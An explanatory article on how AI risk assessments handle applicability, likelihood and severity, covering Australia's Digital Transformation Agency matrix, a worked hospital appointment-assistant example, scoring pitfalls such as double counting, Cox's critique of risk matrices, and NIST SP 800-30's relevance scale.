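# Applicability and likelihood in AI risk matrices

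## The parts of a risk estimate and the ordinary risk matrix

A risk matrix is a table for ranking hazards. One side lists levels of likelihood, the other lists levels of harm, and each cell holds a rating such as Low, Medium or High. The United States Department of Defense included a five-by-four matrix in its system safety standard in 1984. Aviation, drug manufacturing, offshore operations and cybersecurity also use risk matrices, and government departments now apply them to artificial intelligence. They are appealing because people who cannot reliably estimate a probability can usually still choose between "possible" and "unlikely". However, the ratings form an *ordinal scale*, which means that they show High is worse than Medium but not by how much.

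A risk matrix has only two axes, so it has no separate place to rate how far a hazard applies to the project. Some methods for assessing AI systems rate this separately. Breaking a risk estimate into its parts shows what the extra rating adds.

### The parts of an estimate

For a bicycle courier in Oslo in January, ice on the road is a *hazard*, a possible source of harm. Its *applicability* is whether, and in how much of her work, the conditions for the hazard are present. Perhaps one ride in ten crosses icy streets. For a courier in Singapore, the applicability of ice is zero, so the rest of the calculation is unnecessary. *Likelihood* is how probable the harmful event is where the hazard applies, over a stated period or number of uses. Here it is the chance of a fall on an icy ride. Applicability and likelihood together give an *impact estimate*, which is how often she should expect to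 fall on ice in a winter. The estimate doesn't distinguish a bruise from a broken hip, so it must be adjusted for *severity*, how bad the harm would be if it happened. The adjusted estimate determines the hazard's *priority*, its final rank among the hazards of cycling.

An AI project has the same parts. Suppose a government agency puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about student loans, and the hazard is that the chatbot discloses one borrower's private details to another. In one design, the chatbot can open borrowers' files and does so in a third of its conversations, so the hazard applies to that third. Likelihood could be the chance of a wrongful disclosure per thousand of those conversations, and severity depends on what the files contain. In the other design, the chatbot uses only the agency's public web pages. It has no files to disclose, so the agency may well remove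 the hazard from its assessment before anyone rates its likelihood. This yes-or-no test of whether a hazard applies is an *applicability gate*. Removing the hazard may be a mistake if borrowers type their own details into the chat, because the chatbot might then have private details to disclose. Some hazards apply to both designs. For example, a chatbot can invent a repayment rule with or without access to files.

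The chatbot's *stakeholders* are the people who build, use or pay for it, and those it affects. They may disagree about severity. For example, a borrower may think a leaked address is much worse than the agency's web team does.

The standard definition of risk, given in ISO/IEC Guide 51, combines only the probability of harm and its severity. Many international product safety standards are based on this guide. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies the definition to AI and also presents an older account by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 broke risk down into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does?

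Guide 51 includes applicability in the probability of harm. If *a* is the share of uses in which the conditions for the hazard are present, *p* is the probability of harm in such a use, and harm cannot come about in any other way, then the probability of harm in a use picked at random is *a* × *p*. Only this product enters the definition. Kaplan and Garrick's scheme deals with applicability earlier, in the answer to the first question. A scenario that cannot arise in the project will normally be left off the list, so nobody estimates its likelihood. Both treatments are coherent, but both lose information when somebody turns them into a form for busy officials to fill in.

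### The Australian matrix for AI

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, the federal body behind the country's policy on AI in government, publishes an entirely ordinary matrix. It has five levels on each axis, and "consequence" is the agency's word for severity. The ratings come from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, here with consequence down the side and likelihood across the top:

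| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Major | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Severe | Medium | High | High | High | High |

The Digital Transformation Agency attached percentages to the table's likelihood levels for the pilot of its AI assessment tool, which 21 volunteer agencies tried in late 2024. Its *Risk consequence rating advice* defines Almost certain as 91 per cent and above, Likely as 61 to 90, Possible as 31 to 60, Unlikely as 5 to 30, and Rare as less than 5. Touzet and colleagues call this mixture of verbal grades and numbers semi-quantitative. They attribute the reliance on verbal scales partly to an under-developed science of measurement for AI.

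The owners of the student-loan chatbot that can open files judge a wrongful disclosure Unlikely. They rate its severity Moderate, which in the agency's descriptions of privacy harm covers a breach of "moderate amounts of sensitive data" that causes some people inconvenience and distress. The Moderate row and the Unlikely column meet at Medium. If the engineers then restrict each conversation to the logged-in borrower's file, and the owners now judge a disclosure Rare, the rating moves one column to the left, to Low.

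That one step can decide whether a project needs a full assessment. On the pilot form, set out in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, a team whose risks were all Low could recommend going no further, while a single Medium required a full assessment unless the team changed the project. The agency's current tool keeps the distinction by letting an assessment end after four of its twelve sections if every rating is Low and an approving officer agrees. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to adopt the tool for the uses that the policy covers.

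The percentages are ambiguous because the agency's descriptions refer to "the foreseeable future" without giving a number of months or conversations. If a chatbot wrongly discloses something in one conversation out of ten thousand and holds a hundred thousand conversations a year, at least one disclosure within the year is almost certain, even though the risk in any one conversation is low. This is why the definition of likelihood above requires a stated period or number of uses.

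### Where applicability ends up

The pilot form listed nine risks, from discrimination to damage to public confidence, and required teams to rate each one low, medium or high. It had no option for a risk that did not arise. A team whose chatbot read only public web pages still had to rate the likelihood of a privacy harm, and the natural choice was Rare. But Rare is also the correct rating for a chatbot that opens files protected by reliable access controls. For a Moderate privacy harm, both chatbots are rated Low, so the rating alone does not distinguish them.

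The Queensland Government's *ICT Risk matrix*, a general matrix for information technology, explicitly merges applicability with likelihood. Its Rare category covers 0 to 5 per cent and means "Extremely unlikely or virtually impossible". The matrix rates a Rare hazard with Critical consequences as High, so, taken literally, it requires senior managers to review a virtually impossible hazard every quarter. The Australian matrix has a milder version of this problem. It rates a Rare hazard with Major consequences as Medium, which was enough to require the full assessment under the pilot rule. Applicability can also affect the severity rating, because an official who is sure that a hazard cannot arise has a motive to understate its consequences. On Queensland's scale for the consequences of system failures, the lowest level for most kinds of harm is "None or negligible", which such an official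 could choose.

The Australian forms preserve some of the distinction. The pilot form had space for a rationale of up to 200 words per risk, where a careful team could write that the chatbot had no access to files. The current rules preserve more of the distinction, more or less as a side effect. Teams now rate *inherent* risk, which the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* defines as the level of risk before any new controls, given the system's intended scope and function. The chatbot without file access keeps its low likelihood because the lack of access is part of its scope. The chatbot with the lock is rated as if the lock were absent, provided the lock is a new control. If the lock counts as a standard control, the two chatbots get the same rating again. The project's overall rating is the highest of the individual ratings, regardless of the written explanations.

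Judgments about applicability can also go unrecorded when somebody decides which hazards to list, before any rating begins. The page with the Australian matrix gives ten examples of risks that an agency "can consider". An agency that considers only eight of them does not have to record that it left out two, or whether it thought them impossible, trivial or not worth the effort of assessing. With a fixed list, whoever writes the list makes this decision. Intellectual property is among the ten examples but not among the nine risks of the pilot form. The pilot form includes influence on decision-making, which is not among the eight rows of the current Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*. There may be good reasons for each change (influence on decisions overlaps with several of the other entries), but a team that fills in the form sees only the entries that remain.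 The Digital Transformation Agency does advise teams with complex or novel projects to look for impacts outside the tool.

The Australian scheme does use the words "not applicable", but for whole projects rather than individual hazards. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), a team may select them if its project meets none of the criteria that bring a use of AI under the policy and the team carries out the assessment anyway. Neither student-loan chatbot would qualify, because members of the public talk to both directly without human review.

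When two different situations share a cell, it makes little difference to the current rating, but different changes could overturn that rating. The chatbot with the lock is safe as long as the lock works, so the people to ask are the security engineers. The chatbot without files stays safe until somebody connects it to the files. That could be a product manager who wants to show borrowers their balance and has no reason to think of this as a security decision. If the record contains only "Rare", a later reader can't tell which of these changes to watch for.

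In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) propose that assessors first write down the scenarios in which a system will operate, then work out which legal obligations and rights are at stake in each. For instance, "AI in law enforcement" is divided into facial recognition, predictive policing and the evaluation of evidence, each with its own possible violations. This procedure at least lets someone else check how the list of hazards was drawn up.

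### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Research on natural disasters commonly divides risk differently, into *hazard*, *exposure* and *vulnerability*. If the hazard is a flood, exposure is the people, assets or operations in its path, and vulnerability is how easily they are harmed when the water reaches them. A bungalow is more vulnerable than a house on stilts next door.

Applicability covers exposure, together with the prior question of whether the conditions for the hazard exist in the project at all. It does not cover vulnerability. For the chatbot, the exposed people are the borrowers whose files it can open. One of them may be in hiding from a violent former partner, and for her the disclosure of an address would be a catastrophe where for most others it would be a nuisance. Her situation leaves the applicability of the hazard as it was and raises its severity. (Vulnerability can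 also raise likelihood, for instance where a borrower is easier to impersonate than most.)

Exposure is one way to measure applicability, and other measures can give different results. A chatbot might open a file in a third of its conversations but reach only one in fifty of all borrowers, because a few anxious borrowers write every week. Anyone who reports an applicability rating should therefore state whether it is based on people or operations.

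### Two meanings of "impact"

The literature uses "impact" in two incompatible ways. More often it means severity. Touzet and colleagues describe the British government's National Risk Register, which plots impact against likelihood on a matrix, and Queensland's tables of consequences likewise sort them by "type of impact". Elsewhere "impact" means the result of combining applicability with likelihood, before severity is considered. A hazard that does terrible damage but almost never occurs can therefore have a high impact in the first sense and a low impact in the second. This report uses *severity* for the first meaning and *impact estimate* for the second. The meaning of "severity" also varies, since the Australian instructions use it for the final rating read off the matrix, which is closer to priority.

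### Ratings among AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models rate risk less uniformly than governments do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which set out how each company plans to manage risk as its models improve. Most entries rank models by what they can do. OpenAI's, for example, distinguishes models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm from those that could open up new ones. Cohere's entry is the nearest to an ordinary matrix, with four levels from Low to Very High for the "Likelihood and Severity of Harm in Context". Bengio and colleagues add that developers' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, whereas aviation and nuclear power use them.

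Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace it. The score measures something about the hazard, but not who will use the model, on what, or how likely harm is. The *International AI Safety Report* itself describes the task more broadly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises the report's view of risk analysis as determining the likelihood and severity of "identified harms" and deciding whether they call for further action. Identifying harms is a separate, earlier step, so here too, a good part of the judgement about applicability comes before any rating.

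## A worked example: scoring an AI assistant for hospital appointments

In this invented example, a hospital lets patients book, move and cancel appointments by writing to an AI assistant, which handles 100,000 messages a year. The hospital's safety team lists three hazards. The assistant could treat an urgent symptom as routine and offer a patient with chest pain an appointment in three weeks. It could book two patients into the same slot. It could disclose one patient's details to another.

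Each hazard touches only some of the messages. Two per cent mention a symptom that needs urgent attention, half create or change a booking, and 30 per cent make the assistant open patient records. These shares measure applicability. If *N* is the number of messages, *a* the share and *p* the likelihood of the harmful event in a touched message, the expected number of events in a year is

*E* = *N* × *a* × *p*

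| Hazard | Share of messages touched (*a*) | Probability per touched message (*p*) | Expected events a year (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed urgent symptom | 0.02 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Double booking | 0.5 | 1 in 25,000 | 2 |
| Disclosure of another patient's details | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |

The last column is the impact estimate. This way of arranging the parts of a risk estimate is one option, not a standard. Other methods combine the parts differently or keep them separate. For example, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) gives each way of attacking an AI system two separate levels, one for how feasible the attack is and one for the damage it would do.

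The missed symptom and the double booking have the same impact estimate but call for different remedies. Urgent symptoms come up in only 2,000 messages a year, or five or six a day, and the assistant fails on them fairly often. A nurse could read them all, but the assistant can't be relied on to find them, because a missed symptom is one it failed to recognise. The hospital would need a separate, much cruder filter, perhaps one that forwards any message mentioning pain, breathing or bleeding. Even if that filter forwarded five times as many messages as necessary, the nurse would have fewer than thirty a day to read. By contrast, a clerk would have to check 50,000 bookings to find two mistakes, so it makes more sense to have the booking software refuse a second patient for a slot that is already full.

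The two hazards would also respond differently to a change in how patients use the assistant, which their equal impact estimates do not show. If the hospital advertised it to people recovering from surgery, the share of messages with urgent symptoms might rise from 2 to 10 per cent, which would raise the expected number of missed symptoms from two to ten. The double-booking hazard already applies to half of all messages, so a change in the mix of messages could at most double the expected number of double bookings.

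The two factors also require different evidence. The team can estimate applicability by reading a sample of old messages and counting the cases where the risk applies. To estimate likelihood, it has to test the assistant, and detecting rare failures takes many test messages. If the team writes 300 test messages with urgent symptoms and the assistant handles all of them correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100 (a rule of thumb puts the upper 95 per cent limit at 3 divided by the number of tests). At that rate the hospital would miss twenty urgent symptoms a year, ten times the figure in the table. A first year without failures wouldn't establish the rate either. If failures are independent, a hospital that should expect two a year still has a 14 per cent chance of a year with none.

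### Two readings of applicability

So far, applicability has meant the share of the operation to which a hazard applies. An assessor who writes "applicability: 0.3" may instead mean a 30 per cent *credence*, or degree of belief, that the hazard applies to the project at all.

Suppose the hospital doesn't know whether its supplier's software carries details over from one patient's conversation to the next. If it does, every message is at risk, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disclosure. If it doesn't, this kind of disclosure cannot happen. With *c* for the credence that the hazard applies, the formula is

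*E* = *c* × *N* × *p*

A credence of 0.3 gives 0.3 × 100,000 × 1/10,000, which is again 3 events a year. But the hospital should now expect either about ten disclosures a year or none, rather than about three as under the first reading. The chance of at least one disclosure in the year is 95 per cent under the first reading and 30 per cent under the second. Under the second reading, the sensible next step is to ask the supplier, because the answer may be enough to turn the credence into 0 or 1. Under the first, asking would not change the share of messages that need a patient's record.

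A hazard can involve both kinds of uncertainty. If the software might carry details over, but only in messages that open a record, the full formula is

*E* = *c* × *N* × *a* × *p*

where *a* and *p* are the values that would hold if the hazard did apply. An applicability gate replaces *c* with 0 or 1. This makes the form shorter, and it is harmless when the credence was already close to one end.

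A form with a single applicability rating should state which reading is meant. The car industry has a similar difficulty with exposure, which its safety standard ISO 26262 allows engineers to measure either by how often a dangerous situation occurs or by the proportion of operating time it takes up. Krisper (2021) says in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that switching between the two can change the score entirely. Krisper also says that a borderline drop from the strictest safety class to the next halves the development effort, so a manufacturer has a reason to prefer the measure that gives the lower class.

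### Counting the same rarity twice

The formula works only if likelihood is measured over the messages to which the hazard applies. Incident records usually give a different figure. Suppose the hospital's records show two missed symptoms among 100,000 messages, and somebody enters "2 in 100,000" as the likelihood. This is an average over all messages, including the 98,000 without an urgent symptom. It already equals *a* × *p*, since 0.02 × 1/1,000 is 2 in 100,000.

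If the form then multiplies by applicability, the result is 100,000 × 0.02 × 2/100,000, or 0.04 events a year. The hospital would expect to miss one urgent symptom every twenty-five years, when it actually misses two a year. The estimate is fifty times too low because multiplying by applicability counts the rarity of urgent symptoms a second time.

The same mistake distorts the estimates less for hazards that arise in more of the operation. It halves the estimate for double bookings, from 2 a year to 1, and reduces the estimate for disclosures from 3 to 0.9. This changes the ranking, with double bookings now first, disclosures close behind, and the missed symptom far below both. In general, the mistake most underestimates hazards that arise in a small part of the operation, which may well include the most serious ones.

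The opposite mistake, applying the probability per message with an urgent symptom to all messages, gives 100 missed symptoms a year. Readers will probably notice that this figure is absurd, but they may not question 0.04 because it looks like good news. The simplest protection against both mistakes is to write the denominator next to every likelihood, as in "per message with an urgent symptom" or "per message of any kind".

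The same error can occur with credences. An expert who puts the chance of a disclosure this year at 30 per cent because they think the supplier's software is probably safe has already allowed for the possibility that the hazard does not apply. Multiplying the 30 per cent by *c* would count that possibility twice.

### From numbers to scores

Many teams have no figures good enough to multiply, and choose levels instead. The spacing of the levels then determines how to combine them. Here is a scale on which each step up means ten times as much:

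| Level | Applicability: share of messages | Likelihood: probability per touched message |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The team gives each value the nearest level, judging nearness by ratio. Disclosure touches 0.3 of messages, which is 3 times 0.1, while 1 is 3.3 times 0.3, so it narrowly gets a 3. The three hazards score as follows:

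| Hazard | Applicability level | Likelihood level | Sum | Product | Expected events from the real figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed urgent symptom | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Double booking | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Disclosure | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Levels like these are logarithmic, so adding them corresponds to multiplying the quantities they represent. A hazard with applicability 2 and likelihood 4 applies to 1 in 100 messages and causes harm in 1 in 1,000 of those. A hazard with applicability 3 and likelihood 3 applies to 1 in 10 messages and causes harm in 1 in 10,000 of those. Both cause harm once per 100,000 messages, and both pairs of levels add up to 6. Multiplying the levels gives 8 and 9, even though the two hazards cause harm equally often.

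Multiplication can even reverse the order of two hazards. With a fifth likelihood level for 1 in 100, a hazard scored 1 and 5 causes one event a year and a hazard scored 2 and 3 causes one every ten years, yet their products, 5 and 6, rank the second hazard higher. The risk consultant Julian Talbot prints sums in the cells of a five-by-five matrix and claims in *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017) that multiplying would rank risks in the same way. This example shows that he is wrong, because the first hazard has the higher sum, 6 against 5, but the lower product.

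Multiplying is correct for measured quantities such as shares and probabilities, but neither multiplying nor adding is meaningful on a purely ordinal scale. Krisper asks what it could mean to multiply "high risk" by "low severity", and points out that replacing the words with 3 and 1 makes the question easier to overlook but doesn't answer it. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem because its steps have a known size.

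Some established methods add their scores. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices* reproduces a shipping matrix from the International Maritime Organization that adds a frequency index to a severity index and treats the sum as the logarithm of the risk. ISO 26262 likewise rates severity, exposure and controllability on logarithmic scales, and its classes correspond to the sum of the three. By contrast, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI company's framework that multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability" to give every hazard a score from 1 to 64. The evaluation gives the framework 0 per cent for a precisely defined method, partly because the company does not explain how it arrives at the component scores. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell whether a score of 32 means twice the risk of a score of 16.

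Adding the levels does not undo the rounding. Double booking gets a sum of 7, which stands for ten events a year, while the missed symptom gets 6, which stands for one. Each actually causes two events a year, so rounding multiplied the first figure by five and halved the second. A team that has the original figures should rank by those and use the levels only for display.

If a multiplied scale includes a level 0, a single zero makes the whole score zero, however high the other ratings are. Krisper counts this as a defect, but it is the right result for a hazard that cannot arise. On an added scale, a hazard with applicability 0 and likelihood 4 would still score 4, the same as a hazard rated 2 on both. A team that adds its scores therefore needs an explicit check to exclude hazards with applicability 0.

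### Cox's criticisms and the defence of matrices

The missed symptom and the disclosure tie, and the double booking wrongly ranks above both. These are small examples of a general complaint about risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) studied the mathematics of tables that combine frequency with severity and made four criticisms.

The first problem Cox identifies is poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. Very different risks get the same rating. The Ministry of Defence concedes that where neighbouring levels differ by a factor of ten on both axes, risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100.

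A matrix can also put a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper retells an example of Cox's based on an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent", the top level, so only the size of each spill separates them, and the second machine gets the higher rating even though it spills less fuel overall.

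The worst case arises when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that frequent events are mild and severe ones are rare. Suppose both are measured from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two always add up to 0.8. A hazard with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.4 is rated Low because neither value is high, and its risk, the product of the two, is 0.16. A hazard with frequency 0.7 and severity 0.1 is rated Medium because one value is high, but its risk is only 0.07. On these assumptions, every Medium hazard is a smaller risk than every Low one. Cox calls such ratings "worse than useless", since the matrix always ranks a Medium and a Low in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

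The two remaining criticisms are that an organisation cannot decide where to spend money from ratings alone, and that ratings depend on subjective judgements, so two people may rate the same risk in opposite ways.

Cox also set out three conditions for a consistent matrix, which the Eight to Late blog post *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarises. Every risk in the highest category should be larger than every risk in the lowest. A small change in probability or severity should not move a risk directly between those two categories. As far as possible, equal risks should get the same colour. The Australian matrix for AI passes the second test, since none of its Low cells touches a High cell, even at a corner. Applying the other two tests would require putting numbers on its consequence levels. In the oil industry, the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management*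 found that most of the published papers it examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the worst case in practice among twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The deadliest infections were very rare and the most common were mild, which is the negative correlation that Cox warned about (−0.81, where −1 is perfect). The researchers placed the infections in a matrix with levels adapted from Britain's National Health Service, then calculated each risk as frequency times severity. Risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000, but every risk in the medium category was larger than every risk in the low one. The researchers had to add four made-up infections that fitted the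 pattern of the real ones before the matrix ranked a smaller risk above a larger one. Two of these were rated medium although their calculated risks were smaller than that of a real virus rated low.

So the reversal is possible with realistic numbers, but it did not occur among the actual infections. The test also favours the matrix more than most uses would, because the researchers had measured frequencies spanning six orders of magnitude and chose logarithmic scales to suit them. They had to assign the severity figures, from 10 to 100,000, by judgement, so even their "calculated" risks are partly opinion. They advise continuing to use matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

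Talbot accepts Cox's points but disputes their importance. Talbot argues that no tool compares most pairs of hazards correctly, and that the order of the third and fourth risks on a list hardly matters if both need attention. Talbot adds that choosing the remedy is the manager's job, and that most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix in isolation. In a later article, Talbot compares the critics' tests to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't reflect how people use the drug.

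Parts of this are persuasive. The hospital would probably want to deal with all three hazards, and it should fix the double bookings soon, whatever their rank, because changing the software is cheap. Talbot makes the same point about a leaking kitchen pipe, a low risk that a plumber can remove cheaply. The claim about other tools is weaker. With a plain list of expected events, the team can compare any two of the hospital's hazards, and although the estimates may be wrong, the list keeps the information the team had. Organisations also do not always leave the decision to a manager, as the Australian pilot rule about Medium ratings shows.

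Talbot's main practical advice is to define each risk precisely, including its source, the asset at risk and the consequence. This helps people agree on ratings, but it also allows what the Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". If the hospital divides disclosures into leaked addresses, leaked appointment times and leaked medical notes, with one event a year each, all three rank below double booking. The hospital can still add the expected events to get three a year, but it can't add ratings such as Low and Medium.

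Some AI specialists still recommend risk matrices despite the criticisms. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that performs as well as people or better on a wide variety of cognitive tasks). Risk matrices were among the three they "strongly recommended", because matrices make it possible to compare risks and set priorities. They also warned that the ten techniques together would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI.

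### Adding severity

An impact estimate counts a double booking and a missed heart attack as one event each. To turn impact estimates into priorities, the hospital asks patients, clinicians and managers to rate the severity of each event from 1 to 10, assuming it has happened. All three groups rate double booking 1, which puts it last under every rule considered here, and all three rate the disclosure 4. But patients rate the missed symptom 9, while clinicians rate it 4 and managers 2.

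The simplest rule multiplies the expected number of events by the mean severity rating. The missed symptom has a mean rating of 5 and scores 2 × 5 = 10. The disclosure scores 3 × 4 = 12 and ranks first. If the hospital uses the highest rating instead of the mean, the missed symptom scores 2 × 9 = 18 and ranks above the disclosure, which stays at 12.

| Rule | Missed urgent symptom | Disclosure | Comes first |
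|---|---|---|---|
| Events × mean severity | 10 | 12 | Disclosure |
| Events × highest severity | 18 | 12 | Missed symptom |
| Any rating of 8 or more overrides the score | Top priority | 12 | Missed symptom |

The number of events and the ratings are the same in every row. The order depends entirely on how the hospital treats the disagreement.

Taking the mean weights the three groups equally, but the hospital could choose other weights. If the patients' rating had a weight of *w* and the other two groups shared the rest equally, the severity of the missed symptom would be 3 + 6*w*. The missed symptom would come first only if its severity exceeded 6, so the patients would need more than half the weight. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes moral as well as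 technical judgement, and that neither safety engineers nor their managers should make that judgement alone.

Taking the mean also treats severity ratings as measured quantities, so that an 8 is twice as bad as a 4. The raters may instead have understood each extra point as a doubling of the harm. A mean rating of 5 would then correspond to 32 units of harm and a rating of 4 to 16. The missed symptom would score 2 × 32 = 64 against 3 × 16 = 48, and would come first even under the mean. The hospital would have to ask its raters how they understood the scale before trusting a gap as small as 10 to 12.

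It should also ask why the ratings differ. The managers may have given a 2 because they think missed symptoms are rare, in which case their severity rating already includes likelihood and the score counts it twice. The clinicians may expect a receptionist to notice the mistake in time. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings like these, but the ratings may still differ. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that ratings of hazards in public leisure activities remained widely scattered even after lengthy reflection. They traced the differences to people's worldviews and beliefs, which assessors seldom acknowledge openly.

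The phrase "the patients' severity" is also ambiguous. In the hospital's exercise, it means how severe the patients think the harm is, whoever suffers it. The assessment framework *AI Harmonics* (2025) instead rates how severely the system can harm each stakeholder group. On that approach, managers would get a low value for a missed symptom because they are not the ones who fall ill, and averaging their value with the patients' would make little sense.

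Using the highest rating prevents an average from hiding a serious concern. Talbot similarly recommends rating each kind of consequence, such as injury, cost and reputation, and using the highest credible rating. The rating must be credible because almost any event could conceivably lead to a death. When the ratings come from different groups of people, however, each additional group can raise the highest rating but never lower it, so a hazard rated by ten groups will tend to outrank one rated by three. If one group gives every hazard a 10, all hazards have the same severity value and only the number of events separates them.

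Both rules still multiply severity by the impact estimate, so a small enough estimate can outweigh any severity. Suppose the team makes the double-counting mistake and arrives at 0.04 missed symptoms a year. Even with the patients' severity rating of 9, the score is 0.36, far below the disclosure's. An override that sends any hazard rated 8 or more for severity to the top of the list would protect the hospital from this mistake, because the missed symptom would stay there whether the estimate was 2 or 0.04. This is the best reason for using an override where the estimates of applicability and likelihood are poor.

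The override ignores good estimates as well as bad ones. It treats a hazard that the hospital should expect once in ten thousand years the same as one it should expect every month, and if many hazards pass the threshold, the hospital needs some other way to rank them. The threshold also makes one rating point decisive. A hazard with 0.04 expected events goes to the top if its ratings are 8, but scores 0.28 and drops to the bottom if they are 7.

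A milder form sets a minimum rating and lets likelihood raise it. The Digital Transformation Agency's matrix does this for Severe consequences, which it rates at least Medium, and High once the event is at least Unlikely. The Ministry of Defence reproduces an older British defence standard that never puts a catastrophic accident in the lowest of its four classes, even when its frequency is "Incredible". The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) goes further and, at the impact assessment stage, leaves probability out of the ranking or considers it only after severity.

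All these overrides act on the severity rating, so they work only for hazards that reach that stage. If the hospital had decided at the applicability gate that an appointment assistant does not deal with symptoms, it would never have collected the patients' severity rating of 9.

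## Security assessment: NIST's relevance rating and a 2026 method for AI projects

Computer security has its own applicability gate, in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), also known as Special Publication 800-30 Revision 1. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an American federal agency. It wrote the guide with defence and intelligence officials for use on government information systems. In the guide, a hazard is a *threat event*, such as a fraudulent email, a disk failure or a flood at the main building. Its cause is the *threat source*, such as a criminal, a careless employee or an ageing disk. The guide's word for severity is *impact*.

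### The relevance scale

For each threat event, the assessor chooses one of six values for its relevance to the organisation:

| Relevance | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The organisation itself has seen the threat event |
| Expected | The organisation's peers or partners have seen it |
| Anticipated | A trusted source has reported it |
| Predicted | A trusted source has predicted it |
| Possible | A somewhat credible source has described it |
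| N/A | The threat event does not currently apply |

The first five values rank the evidence that the threat is real. If a hospital's own staff have received fraudulent emails, the threat is Confirmed, and if only a neighbouring hospital's staff have, it is Expected. None of the five measures how much of the hospital's work the threat affects, so an attack that once reached a single laptop ranks above one that a trusted source predicts for every computer in the building.

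Only the last value, N/A, involves applicability. NIST gives three grounds for choosing it. The event may depend on a technology, architecture or process that the organisation doesn't have. It may need a condition that is absent, such as a site in a flood plain. Or the organisation may have detailed information that no adversary is expected to attempt it. The first two grounds concern applicability, but the third is a judgement about likelihood, since an attack can be possible even if nobody wants to carry it out.

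The form for deliberate attacks has thirteen columns, and relevance is the sixth. If the relevance rating does not meet the organisation's criteria, the instruction is "do not complete the remaining columns". This leaves seven columns blank: the organisation's weaknesses, their severity, three likelihood ratings, the impact and the final risk.

Each organisation chooses its own cut-off. NIST expects cautious organisations to consider a wider range of values, and those with more tolerance for risk to ask for substantive evidence first. An organisation could, for example, stop after Expected and consider only events that it or its peers have observed. That test would be hard to meet for a new AI product, because people have had little time to use or attack it. A threat that fails the test gets the same blank columns as one that cannot arise, although weak evidence is a much poorer reason to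 ignore a threat.

Screening events by relevance saves a lot of work, because the guide's examples of adversarial threat events run to several pages. ICANN's *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an outline that adapts the method to the internet's domain name system, describes these examples in a note as a "giant list" that "we need to radically thin".

### One threat through the tables

Suppose the hospital with the appointment assistant assesses phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted sender to obtain passwords. The ratings below are invented, but the tables are NIST's. Staff have already received phishing emails, so the threat is rated Confirmed and stays in the assessment.

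The assessor next rates the likelihood that somebody initiates the attack, considering the attackers' capability, their intent and whether they target the hospital. Here it is Very High, which means "almost certain". A separate rating covers the likelihood that the attack, once initiated, causes harm. This depends on the hospital's weaknesses and safeguards. The email filter is decent, but a stolen password is enough to log in, so the assessor chooses Moderate, or "somewhat likely". The guide combines the two ratings as follows, with initiation down the side and harm across the top. In the cells, VL, L, M, H and VH stand for the five levels from Very Low to Very High:

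| Initiation | Very Low | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | L | M | H | VH | VH |
| High | L | M | M | H | VH |
| Moderate | L | L | M | M | H |
| Low | VL | L | L | M | M |
| Very Low | VL | VL | L | L | L |

The Very High row and the Moderate column meet at High, which is the overall likelihood. The assessor then rates the impact. An intruder could lock the booking system and close the clinics for days, and the guide's description of High impact includes being unable to perform a primary function. A second table, with overall likelihood down the side and impact across the top, gives the risk:

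| Overall likelihood | Very Low | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | VL | L | M | H | VH |
| High | VL | L | M | H | VH |
| Moderate | VL | L | M | M | H |
| Low | VL | L | L | L | M |
| Very Low | VL | VL | VL | L | L |

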